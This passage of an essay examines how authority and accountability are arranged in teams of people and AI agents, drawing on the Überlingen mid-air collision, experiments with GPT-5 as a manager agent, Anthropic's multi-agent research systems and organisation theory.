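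The method repeats a cycle of seven steps:

1. Experienced operators describe the work, and designers draw it as a diagram of tasks.
2. The designers work out which functions the tasks require and divide them between people and machines.
3. They build a prototype.
4. Operators use the prototype in a realistic simulation.
5. Observers record what the operators actually do.
6. The designers compare this activity with the planned tasks and revise the plan.
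7. They go round again until the results satisfy them.

Boy and Morel used PRODEC in MOHICAN, a French military project that studied how fighter pilots work with a virtual assistant. From pilots' accounts of their missions, the researchers identified three processes that run throughout a flight, such as piloting, and eight that come and go, such as avoiding threats from the ground. They then derived 21 functions. Three pilots flew simulated missions of about an hour in each of five rounds, which became progressively harder. The pilots could delegate tactical jobs to the assistant through a menu or by voice. For some of the voice functions, a person secretly played the part of the machine.

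Comparing plan and activity after the first round showed that the pilots needed someone to remind them of the safe altitude and heading, a function nobody had listed. The designers added this to the next version of the assistant. Pilots trusted it in easy missions, but their trust fell sharply when the missions became difficult and took up more of their attention, which is presumably when they most needed reminders. The final version of the assistant included a running estimate of the pilot's workload, which matched heart-rate measurements closely.

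The study illustrates well how a simulation can improve a score, but it is weak evidence that PRODEC is better than other methods. Only three pilots took part, and no second group of designers worked on the same problem with a different method. Most of the criteria relied on interviews and questionnaires. Boy and Morel call the study "essentially methodological" and the method a work in progress.

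The method also depends on the scenarios. The missing reminder came up because the pilots were doing what pilots normally do. A helicopter at the lake would come up only if somebody thought to put one in the simulation. It would therefore help to let people outside the design team, such as the crews from the next county, write some of the scenarios.

### Machines as managers

Masters and colleagues propose a "manager agent" that would do both jobs for a team of people and machines. It would break a goal into tasks, assign them, monitor progress, change the plan when necessary and report to the person who set the goal. That person would keep control of the overall aims and leave moment-to-moment management to the agent.

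They tested the idea on 20 simulated projects, including an airline launch, a marketing campaign and a university's accreditation. Each project began with a list of tasks and the links between them. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as manager in three ways, with five runs of each project. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| How the manager worked | Achieving the goal | Keeping to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Took types of action at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |
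| Chose its actions one at a time | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigned every task at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start and then left the workers alone came closest to achieving the goals. Masters and colleagues suggest that managers' interventions can do harm. The manager that chose its actions one at a time kept to the constraints better but took an average of 46.9 hours per project. Assigning everything at once was much quicker in 16 of the 20 projects.

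The step-by-step manager's actions suggest that this result isn't a clear victory for composing over coordinating. Over 100 runs it took 3,854 actions, of which about three-quarters assigned a task to a worker and only 15 checked on status. It could see the task list without asking, so it still had some information about the work. But it spent most of its effort assigning tasks one by one, which is closer to slow composing than to coordinating. The rival that assigned everything at once also had a lot of help, because the researchers had already divided the goal into tasks.

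The step-by-step manager completed 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.31 for achieving the goal. Perhaps it composed the work poorly, adding tasks that contributed little to the goal.

The older GPT-4.1, which managed step by step, behaved more like a coordinator. It sent 509 messages to GPT-5's 213 and made 126 status checks, but it split up a task only 15 times, compared with 217 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got closer to the goals, and the two models scored about the same on the other measures of quality. Newer models may well manage better than either. The "human" workers were also simulated, which is a more lasting limitation because the experiment can't show how people would respond to a machine that assigns their work and monitors them.

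In Anthropic's research system, which customers have used, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it because it may lose the beginning of a very long session from its working memory. It then creates several subagents that search at the same time, waits for all of them to report, and decides whether to send out more. One slow subagent can therefore delay the whole system. During the search, the lead can't redirect the subagents, and they can't coordinate with one another. The lead is therefore like a composer who returns between movements to write the next one, with no conductor during the movements themselves. Anthropic's engineers wanted to let agents work without waiting for one another, but expected this to make it harder to combine results and contain errors.

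The system beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. Some of the gain probably came from doing more work rather than from organising it well.

By 2026 Anthropic was selling a similar arrangement to laboratories. According to R&D World, its Claude Science product has a coordinating agent that creates specialist subagents, and a separate agent that checks citations and calculations before anyone sees the results. Keeping the checker separate seems sensible, since a coordinator may not be the best judge of a plan it helped carry out. It is still unclear whether anyone can successfully orchestrate people and AI agents together, and *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows* (Lawless, Brambilla and Russell, 2026) invited researchers to study the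 question.

### Who composed the 950-agent search?

In a mixed team, it can be hard to tell who the composer is. In 2026, Anthropic ran a project in which AI models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The models received roughly 16,000 words of instructions, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the company then left them to work alone. They chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, although for some targets none did. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes human involvement beyond the prompt as minimal and expects that expert guidance during the work would improve the results.

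Here people composed the plan in a long prompt, and a machine coordinated the work. The machine also did some composing, since people left the choice of binding site to it. But the prompt shows roughly which decisions people made and which they left to the machine.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a more contentious search, in which about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours looking through DNA data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that one of them noticed a set of repeats by eye. The repeats surround a known enzyme and resemble the pattern that led scientists to CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude found the system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

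Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when somebody works out what the cluster does, which nobody has yet done in this case.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection, casting doubt on the claim that the AI made the breakthrough independently (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Mestre said that the Copenhagen team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude, and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did.

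The phrase "high-level direction" doesn't establish how much of the composing the agents did, because it could describe very different briefs. If the scientists asked for any uncatalogued enzyme system, the agents would have chosen where to look and what counted as odd, and so done much of the composing. If the scientists asked for repeats near one particular family of enzymes, their brief would have been just as short but contained most of the idea, and the 950 agents would mainly have provided a fast search. People could also have shaped the result afterwards by choosing which of the agents' findings to pursue in the laboratory.

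Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, suggests asking who frames a problem, who redirects the work and who answers for the outcome. Jadad worries mainly about organisations that still call a decision human-led after a machine has taken over the framing, but recognises that work can also look automated while human judgement still decides the most important points. The Claude search would be an example of the second case if the scientists' brief already contained most of the idea.

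The useful evidence for choosing between these accounts would be the wording of the brief, any messages people sent during the search, and the list of findings from which they picked this one. The number of agents and the hours they worked don't help, since 950 agents could work for 21 hours under either brief.

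## Authority and accountability when several agents can lead

The 950 agents can't answer for the search, whatever their brief contained. If the result turned out to be wrong, a person at Anthropic would have to explain why. A team in which several members can lead has to settle in advance who may decide at each moment and who answers for the result.

### Four ways to arrange authority

Members *share* authority when they have to make the same decision together. The fire team's two sector leads would share it if both had to consent to any drop on the road itself. Jadad describes a researcher and an AI system that work for weeks on complex data, each able to change the direction of the work. But Jadad adds that the two need not have equal legal authority, so this is a better example of shared influence than of shared authority.

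Members *distribute* authority when each has the final say over a different matter. A controller decides how high an airliner should fly, and the captain decides how to reach that altitude. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance device, took over some of the controller's decisions.

*Delegating* authority means letting somebody else use it within limits, while keeping the right to take it back. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an example near Lake Constance, where Germany lets the Swiss centre in Zurich control some of its airspace.

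*Trading* authority means passing it to another member during the work, and often back again. The UK CAA's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives an example. When a pilot leaves the assigned path to obey the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the controller stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others. The controller becomes responsible again once the crew reports being back on the assigned path and the controller acknowledges this, or once the two agree on a new path.

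One operation can combine several of these arrangements. On the night of 1 July 2002, air traffic control in Zurich had delegated authority over part of German airspace, the controller and pilots each had their own decisions to make, and TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, could take over from the controller at a few seconds' notice. The rules for that takeover were unclear, and two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

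### The collision over Überlingen

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the accident from flight recorders, radar and the memory of a damaged TCAS computer. A Tupolev 154 was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near Überlingen.

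One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, so it no longer displayed a warning that would have alerted the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty. Then a delayed Airbus arrived for the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen, and the controller had to work at two screens and on two radio frequencies. To keep the Tupolev and the Boeing properly apart, he needed to tell one of them to descend by 21:33:49, but he did so a minute late.

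| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent and the captain obeys | |
| 29 | Crew keeps descending | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
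| 19 | | | Controller reports traffic on the Tupolev's right; it is on the left |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | Controller is busy with the Airbus and misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

The Tupolev's captain was flying, with an instructor beside him to prepare him for Barcelona. The airline's documents named the captain as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. When TCAS ordered the climb, the copilot said so, and the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked whether to descend, but the discussion ended when the controller gave a second instruction. Seconds before the impact, the copilot repeated that TCAS was ordering a climb. He was right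 both times, but he had no authority and nobody pursued the point. The investigators believe the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The Boeing's copilot had just gone to the lavatory, so the captain was alone at the controls. He began the descent within about two seconds of the TCAS order. The crew reported the descent 23 seconds after the order, when the copilot was back and the frequency was free. The controller missed that report, so he never knew that TCAS had given any orders or that both aircraft were descending.

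A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, had seen the danger more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required controllers to coordinate with the responsible colleague, in this case the one in Zurich, before acting outside their own area. The investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to the emergency frequency, so a broadcast might not have helped. Still, the fire team would do well to let any member broadcast a warning about any sector.

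### What the rules said, and how they changed

In 2002, a pilot could find official support for following either TCAS or a controller when the two disagreed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, had circulated training guidance in 1997 that told pilots to follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter sent to governments two months after the collision, drew attention to this guidance again. But ICAO's flight procedures described TCAS only as an aid and left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a traffic conflict.

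The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow TCAS orders. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, yet prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The Boeing's crew had clearer instructions and had practised in a simulator, while the Tupolev's crew had passed a course on TCAS but had no simulator practice.

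Other crews had also followed a controller's instruction over a TCAS order. In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots kept descending when TCAS ordered a climb, while the other aircraft was descending on the orders of its own TCAS. Sudden manoeuvres prevented a collision but seriously injured nine people, according to the FAA. Learmount describes another near miss, in which a pilot climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had ordered a descent. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically.

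ICAO then revised its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* to require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre opposite to it. Law (2003), who managed the programme for these devices at the European agency EUROCONTROL, wrote that the amendment made the duty clear. Pilots may still disregard an order if obeying it would endanger the aircraft, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. ICAO also kept the clause about the captain's full authority.

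Under the present rule, pilots must obey the controller until TCAS issues an order, and must then obey TCAS (Drozdowski, *ACAS Bulletin 22*). This arrangement is a heterarchy because the ranking of controller and TCAS reverses at a defined moment, even though a single body, ICAO, wrote the rule.

The device has changed too. The version on both aircraft could reverse its orders when a pilot did the opposite of them, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same height, so the device did not reverse its orders. The BFU recorded this as the design working as specified, whereas EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists it as a flaw that contributed to both the German and the Japanese accidents. A European Commission regulation (2025) requires version 7.1 or a newer system on larger turbine aeroplanes.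 It exempts uncrewed aircraft, so the fire team's drones would need their own rules.

### Two sources of orders

Boy attributes the collision to incorrect use of TCAS. The Tupolev's crew did use it incorrectly, but this explanation leaves out the contradictory instructions they received.

Either order of precedence would probably have saved both aircraft if everybody had followed it. If both crews had obeyed the controller first, the Tupolev would have descended just as it did and the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, so they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If both had obeyed TCAS first, one would have climbed and the other descended. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. The collision is therefore equally poor evidence against a fixed chain of command and against letting the lead change.

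A good general reason to put TCAS first is that it issues an order only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart. The TCAS units on the two aircraft also coordinate with each other, while a controller may not know that they are active. Putting the controller first would have worked at Überlingen only because his instruction, although late, happened to be a good one, whereas in Japan the controller had the wrong aircraft in mind.

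Even with this trade, someone may go on giving instructions for a while without knowing that they no longer count. The fire team's handover along the road takes effect only when the eastern lead replies, but pilots with half a minute left can't wait for a reply. Under the British text, the controller's responsibility ends as soon as the aircraft leaves its assigned path, perhaps before the controller knows it has. The BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS orders to the ground automatically. A drone that rejects a route to avoid a collision could notify its lead automatically too.

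### Does anyone answer when everyone contributes?

Critics of heterarchy worry that it dissolves accountability. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. When the lead changes, several members contribute to the result.
2. None of them controls the whole result.
3. People should answer only for what they control.
4. So nobody should answer for the whole result.

Suppose the eastern lead sends drone 3 towards the road, the western lead takes over the road, and drone 3 drops its water on a firefighter. Each lead can blame the other without lying, because the eastern lead didn't order the drop and the western lead didn't choose the approach.

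Steps 1 and 2 are often true, but they are also true of hierarchies. The Zurich centre had an ordinary management structure. Its manual required somebody to warn neighbouring centres before the telephones were switched off, but it didn't assign the job to anyone, and nobody did it. A fixed ranking settles who may give orders, but it doesn't guarantee that every duty is assigned to someone.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is plausible for blame because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could not have affected. Accountability is different, since an airline captain may have to answer for an accident that happened while the co-pilot was flying.

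Leading at a given moment and answering for the result can therefore be separate jobs. The fire team could decide before the season that the commander answers for every drop along the road, no matter which lead directs it. The commander could use a log of the handovers to account for the drops properly, and each lead would still answer to the commander for their own decisions.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes building this separation into the identity systems of AI agents. "Ownership" ties an agent to the person responsible for it, while "delegation" gives the agent a temporary right to act. In one example, Alice owns an agent and uses a signed credential, valid only for that agent, to let it trade up to $50,000 during a set period. When the period ends, the agent loses the right to trade, but Alice still owns it.

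Separating the two jobs makes it easy to appoint someone who is accountable in name only. Jadad warns that accountability can appear intact because a named person approved a decision, even though systems that nobody can fully describe did much of the work behind it. If Alice doesn't understand her agent's trades, she can compensate people for a loss but can't explain it. Compensation is worth having, and having to pay it gives her a reason to set a low limit, but a family whose house burned down would probably want an explanation too.

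### Blame without control

A clear chain of command can make a person answer for something they could barely influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

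A sector lead in the fire team could easily end up in this position. Suppose all four of the lead's drones announce water drops at once, each with a 30-second countdown, and the lead needs 15 seconds to judge each drop. The lead can judge only two before the countdowns end, so the other two go ahead unexamined. Because the lead had the authority to stop all four, an investigator who looked only at the chain of command would hold the lead responsible for every drop.

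The Zurich controller fits the description in part, because he had some control, though less than his position suggested. In 2004 a bereaved relative killed him in an apparent act of revenge. The BFU, whose task was to prevent accidents and not to assign blame, found causes well beyond him, including how managers staffed the night shift. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes his employer, Skyguide, as the most widely criticised party and reports that it accepted criticism of its training and safety management. But the BFU also concluded that one controller could have handled the three aircraft safely.

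Heterarchy does not automatically protect people from being held accountable for choices they did not make. If the western lead says "I have the road" five seconds before a bad drop, the log will show the western lead in charge, although the eastern lead made every important choice. Under either structure, a team should check what each accountable person could have known, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the action. If someone had too little information, time or control, the team should give that person more time or information, or make somebody else accountable. For the sector lead, a simple remedy is to allow only two countdowns at once.

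### Passing authority down a chain of agents

Accountability becomes harder to trace when agents hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for these delegation chains, in which any member may be a person or a machine.

For example, the western lead asks the planning agent to protect a farm. The agent gives the job to drone 5, which asks drone 6 to check the barn roof for sparks. The proposals would work roughly as follows:

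- **Permissions shrink at each step.** The lead may order drops anywhere in the west. Drone 5 gets permission to drop water at the farm for the next ten minutes, and drone 6 gets permission only to look. A fault in drone 6 then can't release any water.
- **Signed reports travel back up.** Drone 5 checks drone 6's work and signs a report for the planning agent. The agent doesn't watch drone 6 directly, but it does have to judge how well drone 5 checks others.
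- **Members delegate only what somebody can check.** If nobody can verify that the farm is "protected", the agent divides the job into smaller ones with results that somebody can verify, such as a roof with no hot spots.
- **Irreversible actions get more supervision.** If drone 6 fails to finish its search, another drone can take over automatically. If something goes wrong with a drop near people, the drones stop or refer the matter to a person.

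Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions to lapse along the whole chain if an agent starts to behave suspiciously.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about too much obedience. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can pass through one obedient agent after another, so Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests even when nothing forbids them. They borrow another idea from aviation, the "authority gradient", a gap in rank or experience so wide that it impedes communication. The Tupolev's copilot did speak up, twice, which suggests that teams need to oblige someone to respond as well as encourage juniors to object.

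The reports are the weakest part of these proposals. A signature proves who vouched for the work, but not that the work was good. If each report is accurate 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the reports in a chain of five will be accurate only about 77% of the time. Important results therefore need at least one direct check by someone near the top.

Restricting permissions would not have prevented the Überlingen collision, because the controller and TCAS were both authorized to give the instructions they gave. A drone that can receive valid orders from two chains of command needs a rule for which one to follow.

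### What the law asks of the person in charge

Few rules require a person to make every decision. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department wide discretion.

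The European Union's AI Act is more specific about civil systems that it classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively and, where appropriate, stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should protect some overseers from the problem Elish describes, in which people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

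Neither text requires the person in charge to lead all the time, so a team could pass the lead between people and machines as long as a competent person can step in.

In the narrow matter of collision avoidance, civil aviation goes further and requires a captain to obey a machine over a human controller. The captain remains responsible for avoiding a collision. This differs from a crumple zone because the captain may refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft, and the rules specify when the controller's responsibility ends.

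In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing much more authority to AI. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported keeping people in charge. Newsweek reported, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its story.

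Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. TCAS clearly completes a task, because it decides one thing, for about half a minute, under a rule that people wrote. Other cases are harder to classify. A planning agent that chooses which of two villages gets the last of the water is completing a task, but people in the other village could fairly ask who gave it the right to choose.

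## Which operations suit which structure

Whether a planning agent should choose which village gets the last of the water depends partly on how close the fire is. The leads can put the choice to the commander if the flames are an hour away and the radio works, but someone closer has to choose if both villages have only two minutes. Organisation theorists have tried since the 1950s to work out when decisions are better made at the top and when they are better made lower down. Their best-known arguments are good, but experiments on human teams have supported them less than one might expect.

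### Overload at the top

Jay Galbraith, who studied how companies organise themselves, argued in the 1970s that uncertainty matters most. He defined it as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. The wider the gap, the more people have to find out and decide during the work. In a hierarchy, members handle familiar events by rule and refer exceptions to a superior. As uncertainty grows, superiors receive more exceptions, until those at the top can't keep up.

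The overload can come on suddenly. Suppose exceptions reach the commander at random moments and take 15 seconds each on average, some much longer than others, so the commander can settle about four a minute. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait for an answer, including the time the commander spends on it:

Average wait in minutes = 1 / (4 − exceptions per minute)

The wait is 30 seconds with two exceptions a minute, one minute with three, and two and a half minutes with 3.6. At four a minute, the queue keeps growing. If a fire raises the rate by a fifth, from three to 3.6, the wait for the commander can therefore become two and a half times as long.

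Galbraith's premises are hard to dispute, but they don't by themselves justify heterarchy. He described four remedies: an organisation can accept slower or poorer results, give each group everything it needs so that it passes on fewer exceptions, build better information systems for the people at the top, or let members at the same level settle things directly. Only the last resembles heterarchy, and even that can work within a chain of command.

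More information doesn't always help. Daft and Lengel's *A Proposed Integration Among Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* distinguishes uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from "equivocality", which people reduce by talking until they share an interpretation. A drone's camera can show whether a road is open, but ten more pictures may not settle whether the team should treat a burning farm as lost.

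### Rules, plans and mutual adjustment

Thompson's 1967 book matched each of his three patterns of interdependence with a method of coordination. Rules are enough for pooled work, such as drones searching separate squares. Sequential work needs a plan, so that the drone with water arrives after the drone that finds the fire. Reciprocal work, such as two drones attacking one flank of a fire, needs mutual adjustment, in which members exchange new information as they work. Each method takes more communication and more decisions than the one before, so it makes sense to use the least demanding one that works.

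Supporters of heterarchy can argue from this that when members must keep adjusting to one another, passing every adjustment through a commander wastes time, so members should direct one another. Thompson, more cautiously, expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent members together in small groups with some autonomy, and then to join those groups under larger units. The result is still a hierarchy, much like Simon's "nearly decomposable" systems.

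### Having enough responses

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a more mathematical argument in 1956, the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose the environment can produce D different disturbances, the controller has R different responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then the number of possible outcomes is at least D / R. A team with four responses to 12 disturbances has at least three possible outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs at least 12 responses.

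*Modeling Human-Autonomy Team Coordination using Layered Dynamics* (Gorman, 2021) applies the law to teams, which must be able to coordinate in at least as many ways as their environment demands. This seems to favour spreading out decisions. Suppose each of the eight drones can search, drop water or refill. A commander who gives them all the same order has three options, and two leads who each give one order to four drones have nine between them. If every drone chooses separately, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

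But a commander who addresses each drone individually has the same 6,561 combinations, although using them requires giving eight orders. Most of the combinations are also useless, like the one in which every drone refills at once. Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses but does not specify who should choose among them. A commander with a good playbook may have plenty of variety if the plays cover the right situations.

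Gorman also reports that, in a simulator for treating critically ill patients in flight, teams that reorganised their interactions more performed better. The correlations were about 0.35 in size, so reorganising accounted for roughly an eighth of the variance in performance. Flexibility may have improved performance, or skilled teams may have been both more flexible and better at the medicine. The result concerns patterns of interaction, which can change a great deal while the same person stays in charge.

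### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by their interactions and coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators didn't expect and can't easily see. A railway timetable has thousands of connected elements, but its interactions aren't complex because operators can foresee most of them. Coupling is tight when one event quickly forces the next and there is little slack to absorb a mistake.

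| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable interactions** | Most factories: either structure can work | Dams and railways: central control |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local discretion | Nuclear plants: both at once |

Perrow reasoned that nobody at the top can write instructions for surprises, so complex interactions call for people who are free to investigate on the spot. Tight coupling leaves no time to investigate, so people have to follow the procedure or their superior's orders immediately and exactly. A nuclear plant needs both this freedom and this obedience, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well they are run, and that society should abandon some of these systems.

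The case for local discretion seems stronger than the case for central control, which depends on the centre knowing what to do in time. At Überlingen the controller was the centre, and his order came a minute late. Tight coupling clearly requires a fast response that doesn't contradict anyone else's, and a rule agreed beforehand can provide that as well as a superior can.

The dilemma is also less severe if different members decide different things. A drone could dodge a helicopter on its own, for example, while only the commander may move the whole team to another lake. A team can also loosen its coupling by having two places to refill and one drone in reserve, so that a surprise at the lake delays the operation without stopping it. Neither remedy is always available, and the fire at dusk involves both surprises and little slack.

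### A fighter pilot and drone wingmen

Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023), in *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, applied this kind of reasoning to a mixed team in which an F-35 pilot and several armed or sensing drones, called loyal wingmen, attack an enemy's air defences. Complexity is the number of radars, missile launchers and command posts. Dynamism is how much an additional threat varies, such as the number of enemy fighters arriving. The numbers of targets and friendly aircraft stay the same.

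The comparison covers three ways of designing a team. Levels of automation fix in advance what each machine does alone. Under mixed initiative, whoever is best placed takes the next step. Coactive design builds the machines around what team members need from one another. Levels of automation were expected to work best in simple, stable conditions, where people can foresee the jobs and assign them beforehand. Coactive design, with its constant feedback, was expected to do better when there was too much to foresee.

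The ratings, which draw on workshops with military officers, are as follows:

| Condition | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High coordination, medium cost | Very high coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, high cost |
| High complexity | High coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |
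| High dynamism | Medium coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

These ratings only partly match the theory. Coactive design is never rated above "medium" for coordination, and in complex conditions it ranks below levels of automation, which in theory it should outperform. Its advantage is that it is the only design whose overhead falls as conditions get harder. Mixed initiative ranks first or joint first for coordination in every row, but its overhead is always high because the pilot and drones have to keep exchanging messages. Stensrud and colleagues warn that these exchanges could overload the team in complex conditions.

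*Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024), the extended version, changes two ratings. At low complexity, mixed initiative drops from "very high" to "high", and levels of automation from "high" to "low". If the second change is right, assigning jobs in advance coordinates a team badly in simple conditions and well in complex ones, the reverse of the theory. But the article still describes levels of automation as preferable in simple conditions and gives no reason for the new rating, so a misprint seems more likely.

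The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements. Stensrud and colleagues call them preliminary and don't report how many officers took part. They didn't rate low dynamism or any combinations, so the table doesn't cover situations that are complex but stable. They propose an experiment that would cover all four combinations of complexity and dynamism and vary whether the drone follows a preset search pattern or reacts to what it finds.

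They also warn that mixed initiative, and coactive design even more, may at first be too reactive for time-critical tasks, even though feedback should be most useful when situations change fast. Frequent changes don't always need an instant response, however. Firefighters have time to talk if the wind shifts every five minutes, but not if a tree is falling towards one of them. Stensrud and colleagues suggest combining the designs, for instance by giving a coactive team a playbook, so that members can fall back on a move they all know. A wingman that has to keep radio silence also needs most of its instructions before take-off.

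In all three designs the pilot keeps control of the decision to strike, because the rules of engagement require it. The ratings are therefore better evidence about how much a team should plan and how much it should adjust than about whether its ranking should change.

### What surveys of many teams find

There is much more data on human teams. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams. Teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less viable, meaning less able or willing to keep working together (−0.11).

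These effects are tiny. If both hierarchy and performance follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.08 means that about 47% of the more hierarchical half of teams perform better than the median team, instead of the 50% expected if hierarchy made no difference. An average this close to zero could easily include some operations where hierarchy helps and others where it hurts, so the conditions matter more than the average.

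Classic theories are poor at predicting which operations suit hierarchy. Greer and colleagues expected interdependence and task complexity to change the effect of hierarchy, but neither did so reliably. They also expected hierarchy to help teams by improving coordination, but found no support for that. Hierarchy harmed teams through conflict. It did more damage in teams whose members had different skills and in teams whose ranking could change. An apparent effect of members joining and leaving disappeared after the researchers corrected a coding error.

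The result about skills favors heterarchy, since it suggests that a fixed ranking suits a team of specialists poorly. But the result about changeable rankings suggests a risk. People who can gain or lose rank may compete for it, and passing the lead around could give them more to compete for. A rule agreed in advance might prevent this, because the western lead wouldn't have to win an argument to take over the road, but the meta-analysis doesn't test that. The risk is mainly among the people, since drones presumably don't compete for rank.

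Hierarchy did have an advantage in one condition, when the task was ambiguous. Daft and Lengel instead recommend discussion when people interpret a situation differently. Both could be right if discussion produces a better interpretation but a leader ends the discussion sooner. The fire team could combine discussion and hierarchy by letting everyone speak for one minute before the commander decides.

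"Hierarchy" also has a broad meaning in this research, covering differences in power and status as well as formal command. After the correction, only one of the 54 studies looked at whether influence in a team runs strictly downwards or loops back, as in the circular kind of authority that McCulloch's animal illustrates.

Other research on spreading influence is more encouraging. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* combines 50 results from 3,198 teams and finds that teams that share leadership tend to perform better. The link was stronger in studies that mapped who led whom than in studies that averaged members' general impressions. However, good results may make members more willing to share leadership, and a team with an official boss can share it too.

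Walsh (2017) describes research by Greer and two colleagues which found that hierarchy in companies made people turn on one another when a threat came from outside. Many people believe the opposite, that a clear hierarchy unites a group against a threat. The effect may be different when a fire threatens everybody's lives, because a threat to a company often gives its members something to fight over, such as budgets.

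### Seventeen players and a terrorist plot

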